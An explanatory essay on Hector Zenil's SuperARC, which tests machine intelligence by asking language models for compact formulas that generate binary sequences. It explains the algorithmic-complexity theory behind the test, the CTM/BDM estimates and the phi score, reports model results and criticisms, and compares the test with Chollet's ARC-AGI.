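# SuperARC: Hector Zenil's compression test for general intelligence and superintelligence

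## What SuperARC is and the theory of compression behind it

SuperARC is a test of machine intelligence in which a system is given a sequence of numbers and must produce a program or formula that generates it. Answers score better if they are shorter than the data they explain. For the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a program that simply prints those five numbers is correct but scores almost nothing, because it contains the whole sequence. A loop that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 is also correct, and it can continue the sequence with 6, 7 and so on. The designers regard this ability to find a compact rule that reproduces and extends data as central to scientific intelligence. They want to measure it without relying on human knowledge or ways of thinking.

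Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London and founder of the company Oxford Immune Algorithmics, leads the group behind SuperARC. King's College London announced the work on 22 April in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025). *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory and the results, with Zenil as senior author. Nature Communications received the manuscript on 23 June 2025, accepted it on 8 May 2026 and published it on 3 June.

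SuperARC is mostly used to test large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers often talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the full human range of abilities, and of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would go beyond it. Neither term has an agreed definition. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil describes a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable. The group reports that current LLMs are nowhere close to that standard.

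### Shortest programs

The theory goes back to work in the 1960s by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin. Its basic quantity is algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then stops. In symbols,

K(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s }

where s is the string, U is a universal computer (one that can run any program), p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. A million zeros have low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because there are too few short programs to go round. Fewer than one string in five hundred has a program even ten bits shorter than itself.

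Algorithmic probability approaches the same string from the other side. Suppose that coin tosses choose the program, bit by bit. What is the chance that the computer outputs s? A particular program of length |p| comes up with probability 1/2^|p|, so the answer is a sum over all the programs that produce s:

m(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over every p with U(p) = s

Short programs count most because random typing is more likely to produce them. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) illustrates this with π. The probability of typing its first 2,400 digits at random is 1 in 10^2400. Typing random programs is far more likely to produce those digits, because a short program can generate them all. If that program took 500 bits, the probability of typing it would be about 1 in 10^150, which is still hopeless in practice but vastly higher than 1 in 10^2400.

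The coding theorem ties the two quantities together:

| −log₂ m(s) − K(s) | < c

If random programs produce a string one time in 1,024, its complexity is 10 bits, give or take c. The value of c is the same for every string, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is small.

A similar constant enters with the choice of programming language. Any universal computer can imitate any other with the help of a translator, so the complexities that two languages assign to a string differ by at most the length of that translator. This is the invariance theorem, and it is why the theory can speak of the complexity of a string at all. For a string of a billion bits the translator hardly matters. For a string of twelve bits it can swamp everything else. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* take this to its limit: the 2021 notes point out that for every string some perfectly respectable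 reference machine gives it complexity zero. (Think of a language in which the empty program prints exactly that string.)

No procedure can compute K for all strings. Paul Vitányi, a computer scientist in Amsterdam and co-author of the standard textbook on the subject, reproduces the proof in *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?* (2020). Suppose some program computes K. Then a programmer could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. The second program is short, since writing down "a million" takes only about twenty bits and the rest is of fixed length. Yet it prints a string that, by assumption, no program shorter than a million bits can print, so the program for K cannot exist.

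The length of the shortest program that prints s can still be approximated from above, by running every candidate program for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one that has printed s so far. The estimate eventually falls to the true value, but nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet stop with the right output.

### What ZIP misses

Programs such as ZIP are the usual practical substitute for K. They shorten a file by exploiting repeated stretches and frequent symbols, which is called statistical compression. The digits of π have almost no such regularities. As far as anyone can tell, every digit, and every block of digits of a given length, occurs about equally often, as in a random sequence. A short program can generate these digits, but a method that only counts repeats will never find it.

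Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call regularities of this second sort "recursive", meaning that a generating program captures them and statistics do not. Another example is the sequence of whole numbers written end to end, 123456789101112... Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, argues that ordinary compressors would fail in the same way on most of the roughly 332,000 entries then in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, though each has a rule. SuperARC's claim to test something deeper than pattern matching depends entirely on this difference between what programs and statistics can capture, so the test needs a way to measure it.

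### From counting machines to a complexity score

For short strings, they use the Coding Theorem Method (CTM), which estimates how often random programs produce a string, then uses the coding theorem to convert that frequency into a complexity value. The programs are small Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure.

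It begins with a list of every machine that has a given number of internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each machine starts on a blank tape and runs. Some never stop, so the researchers need to know when to give up. For machines with up to four states mathematicians have worked out the answer: the longest run that ever ends takes 107 steps, and a four-state machine still going after that will go on for ever. The researchers then record what each halting machine has written and compute

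D(s) = (machines that output s) / (machines that halt)

CTM(s) = −log₂ D(s)

The more small machines write a string, the lower its value. For example, 001010110101 looks close to random by entropy, the standard statistical measure of how evenly symbols or blocks occur. Its value is lower than its entropy suggests because Zenil and colleagues found many small machines that produce it.

The computation required grows rapidly because there are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines with n states, or 10,000 for two states and more than 26 trillion for five. Even after leaving out redundant cases, Zenil and colleagues needed four hours of computing for the four-state machines and 450 days for the five-state ones. They stopped each five-state machine after 500 steps, a cut-off based on an informed guess, whereas the limit for four states is based on proof. The resulting lookup table covers only short strings.

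For anything longer the group uses the Block Decomposition Method (BDM). It cuts a string into blocks short enough to appear in the table and adds up their values, with a small charge for repeats:

BDM(x) = Σ [ CTM(block) + log₂(number of repeats) ]

The sum has one term for each different block. The string 010101010101 splits into three blocks of four, all 0101, so its score is CTM(0101) + log₂ 3, or one table value plus about 1.6. The string 010100111000 splits into 0101, 0011 and 1000. No block repeats and log₂ 1 is zero, so its score is the sum of three table values. The reasoning is that someone who already has a program for 0101 only needs to be told how many times to repeat it, and stating a number n takes about log₂ n bits.

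BDM is therefore a hybrid. Inside each block it draws on actual programs. Across blocks it only counts repeats, much as entropy does.

### Compression as comprehension

Zenil bases the link between compression and intelligence on the history of science and on Chaitin's phrase "compression is comprehension". To early observers, the planets seemed to wander across the sky without order, and a complete record of their positions would have filled volumes. Newton's laws replaced most of that record with a few equations, which also let us calculate where the planets will be before they get there. Zenil counts that speed as part of a model's value.

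Newton's theory could not account for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit. An astronomer could keep the theory and add a list of corrections, but as Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues observe, such a list becomes about as complicated as the anomalies it describes. General relativity explained both the exceptions and what Newton's theory had already explained with one set of equations. This shortened the total description, which consists of the theory plus whatever must be listed separately because the theory doesn't predict it. On this view, a scientist who finds a shorter total description has learned something about the world, unlike one who can only copy out the observations.

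Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues turn this into an argument about any agent. If an agent finds a compact model that exactly regenerates a set of phenomena and correctly simulates their future, denying that it comprehends them at any level would strain the ordinary meaning of the word. An agent that can only reproduce the surface of the phenomena, by contrast, lacks what people mean by deeper understanding. They conclude that compression is necessary for comprehension, but they limit the claim to scientific and mathematical comprehension, excluding social understanding and common sense.

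The test relies on two assumptions. Treating a high score as a sign of understanding assumes that any system that compresses also comprehends, and treating a low score as a sign of its absence assumes that any system that comprehends also compresses. ZIP is a familiar counterexample to the first assumption, since it compresses a novel without understanding any of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper that also links understanding to compression, replies that even ZIP is sensitive to some structure in the text, and that compression by itself leaves open what has been understood. Zenil would presumably agree, since he has argued for years that counting repeats is the wrong kind of compression. But the reply weakens the slogan that compression is comprehension, because understanding then depends on which structure a system has found, and a measure of length alone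 may not reveal that.

The claim that comprehension is always expressed as compression is harder to defend for a single short answer. A person who understands the rule behind a twelve-digit sequence may still write out all the digits, because the rule would take longer to state.

Other researchers built on this theory before Zenil's group. In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed a formal definition of intelligence based on a variant of algorithmic complexity. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed tests of machine intelligence, some of them based on the same mathematics.

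### Betting on the next digit

SuperARC also treats compression and prediction as one ability, relying on a theorem that a sequence is compressible exactly when some betting strategy can profit from it. The bettor starts with one coin and wagers on each digit of a binary sequence at fair odds, so a correct bet doubles the stake and a wrong one loses it. Mathematicians call the bettor's fortune in such a game a martingale.

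A bettor guessing the digits of 010101010101 can skip the first digit, then bet everything each time that the next digit will differ from the last. Eleven correct bets turn one coin into 2,048 (2^11). The same strategy saves eleven bits, one for each doubling, because anyone who knows it can rebuild all twelve digits from the first. A good betting strategy can therefore be used to compress data well.

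Compression can also be turned into a betting strategy. Before play begins, the bettor divides the coin among all possible programs, giving each program p the share 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits. The bettor then stakes each share on the digits that its program would output. Most shares are lost, but the share of a program that outputs the actual sequence of n digits doubles n times and ends up at 2^(n−|p|), which is large if the program is much shorter than the sequence. If no program is shorter than the sequence, the bettor does not get rich, and this is one of the standard ways to define a random sequence.

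No real bettor could follow this strategy, because there are infinitely many programs to bet on, and some run forever without producing the next digit, with no general way to tell which. The theorem assumes ideal computation with unlimited time, and it holds only up to the same unknown constants. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, who give their own proof in the article's supplement, acknowledge the objection that such connections between compression and prediction hold only under idealised conditions (unbounded data, perfect optimisation, the right built-in assumptions) that are rarely met in practice. The theorem can therefore justify choosing compression as an ideal, but it cannot show that a particular system with limited time must be able to write down a short formula for a particular short sequence in order to predict its next digit well.

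### Can anyone measure it?

The most serious technical criticism concerns the numbers that CTM produces, and it predates SuperARC. In the same 2020 article that sets out the incomputability proof, Vitányi calls the method problematic, mainly because of the constant in the coding theorem. The theorem's proof uses a special machine to decode a complicated code, and Vitányi estimates that describing the machine takes far more than 100 bits. The strings that CTM handles have complexities below about 20, so the error term is several times larger than the quantity being estimated. Vitányi concludes that the approach is "only suggestive and cannot be proved correct".

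The choice of reference machine is a further problem, because the invariance theorem holds only for optimal machines, and not every universal machine is optimal. Vitányi describes a universal machine that accepts a program only if the programmer writes it twice in a row. Every complexity is then twice its value on a normal machine, so no fixed constant bounds the difference between the two.

The group's own figures show the effect of the constant. Zenil and colleagues report a CTM value of 26.99 for 010101010101. This is odd as a length in bits, since the string has only twelve digits and is highly regular. The value is meaningful only in comparison with those of other strings. An earlier paper from the group, *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), acknowledges that the constant remains after the coding theorem is applied.

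Zenil answered Vitányi in the same journal, Entropy, within two months. He conceded that CTM does not prove that its reference machine is optimal, that the constant is under control, or that its rankings would hold on a different machine. He relied on experiments instead. When the group replaced Turing machines with two quite different models of computation, cellular automata and Post tag systems, the short strings came out in a similar order, especially the simple ones near the top. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, found that CTM values also agree with the number of instructions used by the machines that produce each string. Chaitin, who had been an examiner of Zenil's doctorate, wrote that the "dreaded theoretical hole" in the foundations was less serious in practice than people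 had assumed.

Zenil also objects to a double standard, since ordinary compressors have a hidden constant too and are useless on strings shorter than about 1,000 bits. Vitányi defends these compressors by assuming that natural data contain no "complicated mathematical constructs" like π. Zenil replies that such objects are the reason for having a theory of algorithmic complexity.

Both seem to me-free readings of the same evidence.

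The two positions are compatible. The experiments support CTM as a ranking of short strings under natural choices of machine, but they don't show that its values are the lengths of shortest programs, which is what Vitányi denied. Later work on the choice of machine, such as *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity* (2024), is relevant to the complaint about optimality, but an optimal machine only guarantees that the constant is finite.

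BDM adds weaknesses of its own, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concede the main ones. The score depends on block size. In blocks of four, 010101010101 scores one table value plus 1.6, while in blocks of three it splits into 010 and 101, twice each, and scores two table values plus 2. They accept that changing the block size can even change which of two sequences ranks as more complex. BDM can also miss patterns that cross the boundary between blocks. Zenil and colleagues show that when blocks do not overlap, shuffling them leaves the score unchanged, even if the shuffle creates or destroys an obvious pattern.

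BDM is weakest at capturing long-range structure. If a few hundred binary digits of π are split into blocks of twelve, nearly every block will be different. BDM then adds a separate complexity value for each block, without accounting for the single short program that generates them all. Zenil reports that BDM values for π fall below the maximum while entropy stays at its maximum, but that is far from recovering the formula.

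The SuperARC paper defends its use of BDM on three grounds. The models fail mostly on short sequences, where the paper says BDM's estimates are most accurate. The failures are broad, so fine distinctions of complexity do not matter. The paper's own comparison system leads to similar conclusions, even though it searches through actual programs instead of relying on BDM estimates.

The point about short sequences is only partly right. A string that fits in the table needs no cutting, so decomposition adds no error. But the additive constant matters most for those strings, and elsewhere in the article the authors call complexity estimates "less reliable for short sequences" and use a normalised version of BDM to compensate. The search through programs is also not fully independent evidence, because it relies on the same kind of small machines as CTM. The breadth of the failures is the better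 defence. Without estimating complexity, anyone can run a program to see whether it reproduces a sequence and read it to see whether it merely prints the answer.

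## How models are scored, and what the scores show

In SuperARC-seq, the scored version of the test, a model receives a short sequence and has to supply a formula for it. Scoring begins with two checks. The researchers run the formula to see whether its output matches the sequence exactly, and if it does, they look at how the formula produced it.

Correct answers fall into three classes, and wrong answers form a fourth. For the sequence 010101010101, a print answer writes out the twelve digits. An ordinal answer lists the positions of the 1s (2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12), which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard as little better than a copy. Answers in the top class give a rule, such as "start with 0 and keep alternating". They call this class "Non-Both" because its answers are neither print nor ordinal.

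### Calculating φ

The official score, φ (phi), rests on 100 short binary sequences:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model gave a correct rule, ρ₂ the share with a correct ordinal answer, and ρ₃ the share with a correct print answer. Wrong answers earn nothing. Because of the divisors, a model that only prints can score at most 0.01, and one that only lists positions can score at most 0.1.

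Each δ is supposed to show how well the correct answers in that class compress the data. The researchers use BDM to estimate the complexity of both the sequence and the formula. They then normalise the two values, so that 0 is the simplest possible object of a given size and 1 the most complex. For each answer,

δ = tanh (normalised complexity of the sequence / normalised complexity of the formula)

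The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any positive ratio to a value between 0 and 1. If the formula is half as complex as the sequence, the ratio is 2 and δ is 0.96. If the two are equally complex, the formula achieves no compression and δ is tanh 1, or 0.762. The δ for a class is the harmonic mean of its answers' scores, which low scores reduce more than they would an ordinary average.

Claude 3.5, for example, gave rule answers for 6% of the sequences, with a δ of 0.449, and ordinal answers for 14%, with a δ of 0.428. It got the other 80% wrong. Its score is therefore

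φ = 0.06 × 0.449 + 0.14 × 0.428/10 ≈ 0.027 + 0.006 = 0.033

### The results

The published table covers 28 language models and stops at those of late 2025. These are some of its rows:

| System | Rule | Ordinal | Print | Wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM (the group's own method) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
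| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0.004 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 models score zero, with every answer wrong. The table implies that only seven of the 2,800 answers were correct rules, six from Claude 3.5 and one from Llama 4 Scout. Another 290 were ordinal and 600 were prints.

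Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the leading models perform close to pure copying and cannot abstract. They also report that newer versions do worse than older ones, citing the drop from ChatGPT-4.5 to ChatGPT-5 while scores on human-centred tests were rising. They make an exception for Grok, but its scores in the table also fall, from 0.001 for Grok-3 to zero for Grok-4 and Grok-4.1. Zenil's explanation to Nautilus was that the models combine things they have seen before and cannot continue when they run out of them.

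To check robustness, the group drew 100 random samples at each of four sizes (25, 50, 75 and 100 sequences) from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores, which barely changed. This procedure, called a bootstrap, shows that a few unusual sequences did not produce the ranking. It can't show what would happen with another prompt, another run or another kind of sequence. Resampling could hardly have changed the scores of 22 of the 28 models, because each gave the same class of answer to all 100 sequences.

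### Forecasting, code and whole numbers

In one of several other experiments, the group asked three models built to forecast series of numbers, Chronos, TimeGPT-1 and Lag-Llama, to predict the last digit of binary sequences. Some sequences were random. Others, which the group calls climbers, had far lower estimated complexity than their length would suggest. Lag-Llama got 70% of the climbers right, while the other two got about 50%, no better than chance. All three did poorly on the random sequences, as any predictor must. These models are not chatbots like those in the table, so the experiment provides little evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

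In the code-writing experiment, ChatGPT had to produce sequences of whole numbers in seven programming languages, from Python to ArnoldC, a joke language made of Arnold Schwarzenegger lines. Correct programs were mostly print statements, and they became rarer as the sequences became more complex. Mathematica was a partial exception because its built-in functions for many famous sequences allowed shorter programs. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no difference.

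For SuperARC-seq, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also tested the models on 90 sequences of whole numbers. The models gave more rule answers on these and scored markedly higher. The researchers think the models remembered the sequences and their formulas from training. They therefore left these results out of the official score, reasoning that binary sequences are less likely to appear in training data.

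Memorisation may well explain the results for the Fibonacci numbers or the primes. But whole-number sequences also give more evidence about their rule than binary ones do. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 strongly suggests the squares, whereas many simple rules fit any five binary digits. A model that reasons well should therefore do better on whole-number sequences even if it has memorised nothing. To separate the two explanations, a test needs number sequences with newly invented rules.

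Yoran, Zheng and colleagues did something similar at Meta in *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025). They generated sequences by combining simple operations at random, such as counting up in threes, reversing a list or interleaving two lists, and asked models for the shortest Python program that outputs each one. GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 45% of them. The researchers read a small sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and found that only about a fifth merely repeated the data. The operations were familiar, but the models are very unlikely to have seen the particular sequences. So the models can find some rules they haven't memorised, and setting aside all the whole-number results probably understates what they can do.

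### What a fall to zero means

The claim that models are getting worse depends on how φ scores failure. A model that always copies gets 0.008, and one that always attempts a rule but gives a wrong formula gets 0. If a developer's older model always copied and its newer one always attempted a rule and failed, the score would fall even if the ability to find rules had not changed.

Yoran and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring a wrong program as if the model had returned the data unchanged, since anyone storing the data could do the same. Under that convention, ChatGPT-5.2 and the other zero-scorers would get about 0.008, level with the models that printed everything. ChatGPT-5's score would still be lower than ChatGPT-4.5's 0.042, but it would be 0.008 instead of 0. The remaining drop reflects a move away from listing the positions of the 1s, a method the SuperARC group itself doesn't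 count as abstraction.

There is a reasonable case for the harsher rule, because checking a formula against a dozen digits is easy and a model that presents a wrong formula as correct has failed at something that matters in science. I expect anyone using the answer would prefer a plain copy of the digits to a formula that doesn't produce them.

 

The pattern of wrong answers is harder to explain, because most models gave a single class of answer throughout. The sequences differ in complexity, so a model of middling ability ought to solve the easy ones and fail on the hard ones. The uniformity looks more like a habit of responding, or an effect of the prompt or the marking, than a limit on ability. The article's main text shows none of the wrong answers, so readers can't tell a bad rule from a slip in notation. Some wrong answers might be failed copies, since *Frontier Language Models Struggle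 to Copy* (2026) tested five leading models on copying binary sequences and found it a weakness. But these sequences are so short that copying errors are unlikely to account for 100 failures out of 100.

Prompts also affect the results. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues kept theirs minimal to avoid steering the models, even towards better programs. In the code-writing experiment, they asked for code that would produce the sequence, with no explanations, comments or notes. They did not ask for a short program or a general rule, so a print statement was enough to satisfy the request. But the wording can't fully explain why models just repeat the data. Yoran and colleagues asked for the shortest program, and on real audio, text and DNA, more than 95% of the correct programs they sampled still only repeated the data.

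### When printing is the right answer

According to the theory behind SuperARC, no system can do better than printing a random sequence, and the same is often true of a very short one. That answer scores less than 0.01 under φ. If half of a test set were random, a system that answered every item perfectly would score only about 0.5.

Hernández-Orallo (2026) makes a related criticism in *Artificiality's First Exam*. He helped to create the C-test, the 1998 forerunner of SuperARC, and so has a stake in the comparison. A fair C-test question must be "unquestionable", meaning that all the simplest rules that fit the visible terms give the same next term. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this requirement. If each letter appears as many times as its place in the alphabet, the next letter is c, but if every letter after a appears twice, it is d. Hernández-Orallo proves that an unquestionable sequence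 must have a rule that is simpler than a plain listing of its terms, by a definite margin. SuperARC has no such requirement, and he finds it unsurprising that models asked about its mostly binary sequences answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

A sequence can be continued in more than one way, but this affects φ less than it might seem, because SuperARC-seq only checks whether a formula reproduces the digits already shown. The requirement that a rule be shorter than a listing of the digits affects φ directly. Without that requirement, a model that just prints the digits may have missed the pattern or correctly judged that there isn't one worth stating.

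Hernández-Orallo also objects that the sequences form a fixed list. King's College London presented SuperARC as a test that makes it harder for AI systems to cheat by training on the answers. The general framework allows researchers to generate new sequences, but the published scores come from 100 particular ones that the group listed in the article's supplement, so a developer could train on them.

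### The perfect score and the yardstick

The top score in the table, 1.000, belongs to the group's own method, CTM/BDM, which shares its row with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer can run. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that CTM/BDM "would achieve perfect scores in all categories" and that it excels "by design". This wording suggests an expected result, although elsewhere they describe their baseline as a systematic search through actual programs. Either way, the comparison is lopsided, because CTM can largely look up a program for a short string in its stored table, and the complexity estimates in δ draw on the same table.

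It also isn't clear that the baseline compresses short strings in the ordinary sense. Specifying one of the 10,000 two-state Turing machines takes just over 13 bits, more than the 12 bits in a twelve-digit binary string, and specifying a five-state machine takes about 45. These descriptions are longer than the strings themselves, though the machines may still be a good guide to which strings are simple.

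The δ values also raise doubts about the scoring. No language model in the table has a δ above 0.762, the value for no compression, and the models that reach it only print the sequence. Claude 3.5's six correct rules average 0.449, which corresponds to formulas about twice as complex as their sequences. So by the test's own measure, the answers that supposedly show abstraction compress the data less well than plain copies do. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give an intermediate version of the score without the divisors of 10 and 100. On that version, ChatGPT-4o-mini, which printed everything, would get 0.762 and ChatGPT-4.5 only 0.419. The final ranking therefore depends heavily on weights designed to favour rules over copies.

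Part of the trouble may come from the normalisation, which removes the effect of size so that researchers can compare a short sequence with a longer formula. But the theory is about short programs, and without the effect of size, a long, repetitive formula can score better than a short, dense one.

The article also reports no human score on SuperARC-seq. Its authors don't necessarily expect people to do well on such tasks, though they argue that a person with unlimited time could in principle solve them. Without a human score, the table cannot show how far the models are from AGI, if AGI means having the human range of abilities.

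### Other tests of compression

Yoran and colleagues' results support part of the SuperARC group's case. The general-purpose models they tested, all from 2024, compressed badly. Even the models' correct programs were on average longer than the same data compressed by gzip, a relative of ZIP. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o. But larger Llama models generally did better than smaller ones.

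The Meta researchers also trained a small model, with eight billion parameters, on a million pairs of sequences and the programs that generate them. On new sequences of the same kind, it wrote correct programs 92.5% of the time, and these were on average just over half the length of the gzip version. Some of that advantage came from using a compact, purpose-built programming language, whereas the general-purpose models had to write in Python. On real audio, text and DNA, which were unlike its training data, the trained model got almost nothing right.

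Hernández-Orallo's exam gave fresh sequences to twelve LLMs, including newer models. He measures the difficulty of a sequence by adding the number of bits needed to describe its rule in words to the logarithm of the number of steps a small language model takes to carry it out. Performance fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Models that did well also tended to do well on a general index of AI capability (a correlation of 0.76). Some of that agreement is expected, because the exam rewards cultural knowledge. One example of a rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". SuperARC's designers would call that contamination. Even so, the result shows that a test based on complexity need not rank newer models below older ones.

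Two members of the SuperARC group have since produced a more exact test. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language that has only five different instructions. This let them calculate exactly how likely each answer is, given some examples and assuming that short programs are more probable than long ones, without the approximate complexity estimates that SuperARC relies on.

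The researchers tested 105 model configurations, and the best answered 92% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose with model size, unlike the scores in the SuperARC table. The researchers could also examine 46 sets of the probabilities that models assigned to different answers. Of these, 45 were further from the exact calculation than the probabilities of a predictor that chooses at random between 0, 1 and stopping at each step. After seeing more examples, models lost about one correct answer for every two they gained, while the ideal predictor lost one for every nine.

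Ozelim and Zenil write that this gap "cannot be read as irrationality", because they never told the models about the five-instruction language or the preference for short programs. A model could reason sensibly from different assumptions and still end up far from their reference. They name an experiment that would help to settle the question, in which the models learn how the sequences were generated before they answer.

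## Whether a test of intelligence should be modelled on humans: SuperARC and ARC-AGI

Anyone who compares a machine with an ideal reasoner has to assume what that reasoner knows at the start. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, chose to start from what small children know. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, which is the test Zenil most often contrasts with SuperARC.

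Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker then sees one more starting grid and must draw its partner at the right height and width. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. Chollet found that most people can solve most of the puzzles without practice.

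### Chollet's case for a human frame

Chollet argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence in a machine. People who play chess well had to learn the game, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no such ability. Developers can give a machine as much skill as they like by programming in knowledge or adding training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it.

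On this definition, a fair test has to control for what the test-taker already knows. Chollet takes his list of assumed knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth or soon after. The list includes objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. ARC-AGI puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things.

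Chollet justifies basing the test on human knowledge with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. A learner does well only by making assumptions that suit its problems, and human assumptions suit the problems humans face. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess for now. "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary," he writes, rejecting Legg and Hutter's proposal for a universal scale.

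### The mathematics they share

Chollet's formal definition uses the same quantity as SuperARC, algorithmic complexity. Suppose a system trains on some examples of a task and then faces new ones. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and S the shortest program that does well enough on the new ones. The task's generalisation difficulty is

GD = K(S | T) / K(S)

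where K(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has T to work from. If T already copes with the new examples, the difficulty is zero. If T is no help at all, the difficulty is 1. The full version also gives the program access to whatever the system knew at the outset. A system's score on one task is then roughly

skill × GD / (prior knowledge + experience)

with prior knowledge and experience also expressed through algorithmic complexity. Chollet averages this over many tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each. A chess computer with its whole strategy built in would score about zero, because nothing in the task is new to it.

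The two approaches disagree about the shortest program. Chollet describes a system that has seen two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if greater than zero", but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. Chollet concludes that a system which only finds the simplest rule for known data can succeed only where the generalisation difficulty is zero.

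This objection applies only partly to Solomonoff's theory, which weighs all programs and so gives some weight to longer ones. It applies fully to SuperARC's φ, which rewards a single compact formula. SuperARC-seq also checks that formula only against digits the model was already given, so its generalisation difficulty is zero by Chollet's definition.

Chollet's formula has the opposite gap, because it measures information and ignores computing time. Finding a short program can take an enormous search, but the formula gives no credit for doing it quickly. Chollet suggests computing efficiency as a possible addition. ARC-AGI doesn't put the formula into practice either. Chollet lists among the test's weaknesses that its generalisation difficulty is not measured.

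The designers of the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, do use program length to check their own work. This version consists of small video games, each of which is supposed to be new. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

### Is SuperARC free of human assumptions?

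Zenil told Nautilus that ARC is "basically asking a system to behave as a human", and that human behaviour is not necessarily intelligent. He said people fall for fallacies, are not very good at logic or arithmetic, and for a long time dismissed the intelligence of animals.

Chollet grants much of this. He notes that people fail to see intelligence in the camouflage of an octopus, and he sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. ARC-AGI also scores only the finished grid, so a machine can use any method to produce it. Zenil's objection is stronger against the answer key. Many rules fit three examples, and the answer key follows the one that people find natural. A machine could find another rule that fits every example, perhaps an equally short one, and still be marked wrong.

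Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe SuperARC as agnostic about the choice of problems and the observer, but they too had to choose a standard of simplicity. They used small Turing machines, a choice that can matter a great deal for short strings. They also had to choose an encoding. The rule behind the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 is obvious, but it is much harder to see when they are written in binary and run together as 110010011000011001. The group converted its whole-number sequences to binary for part of the scoring and chose to limit the official score to binary sequences.

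Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also use human results to support their complexity measures. They cite their earlier finding that people are best at producing random-looking sequences at about age 25, and point out that this agrees with what psychologists know about ageing.

SuperARC is modelled less on humans than ARC-AGI is, but it still makes assumptions, so Chollet's main argument holds. Zenil could fairly reply that a preference for short programs is a cleaner assumption than a list of what young children know. Chollet says the exact content of that list is an open question.

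The two kinds of assumption can also be combined. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) introduces AlexNot, an ARC solver with no neural network. It searches for programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, weighing each program's errors against its complexity. The search repeatedly changes and selects candidate programs, guided by pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle.

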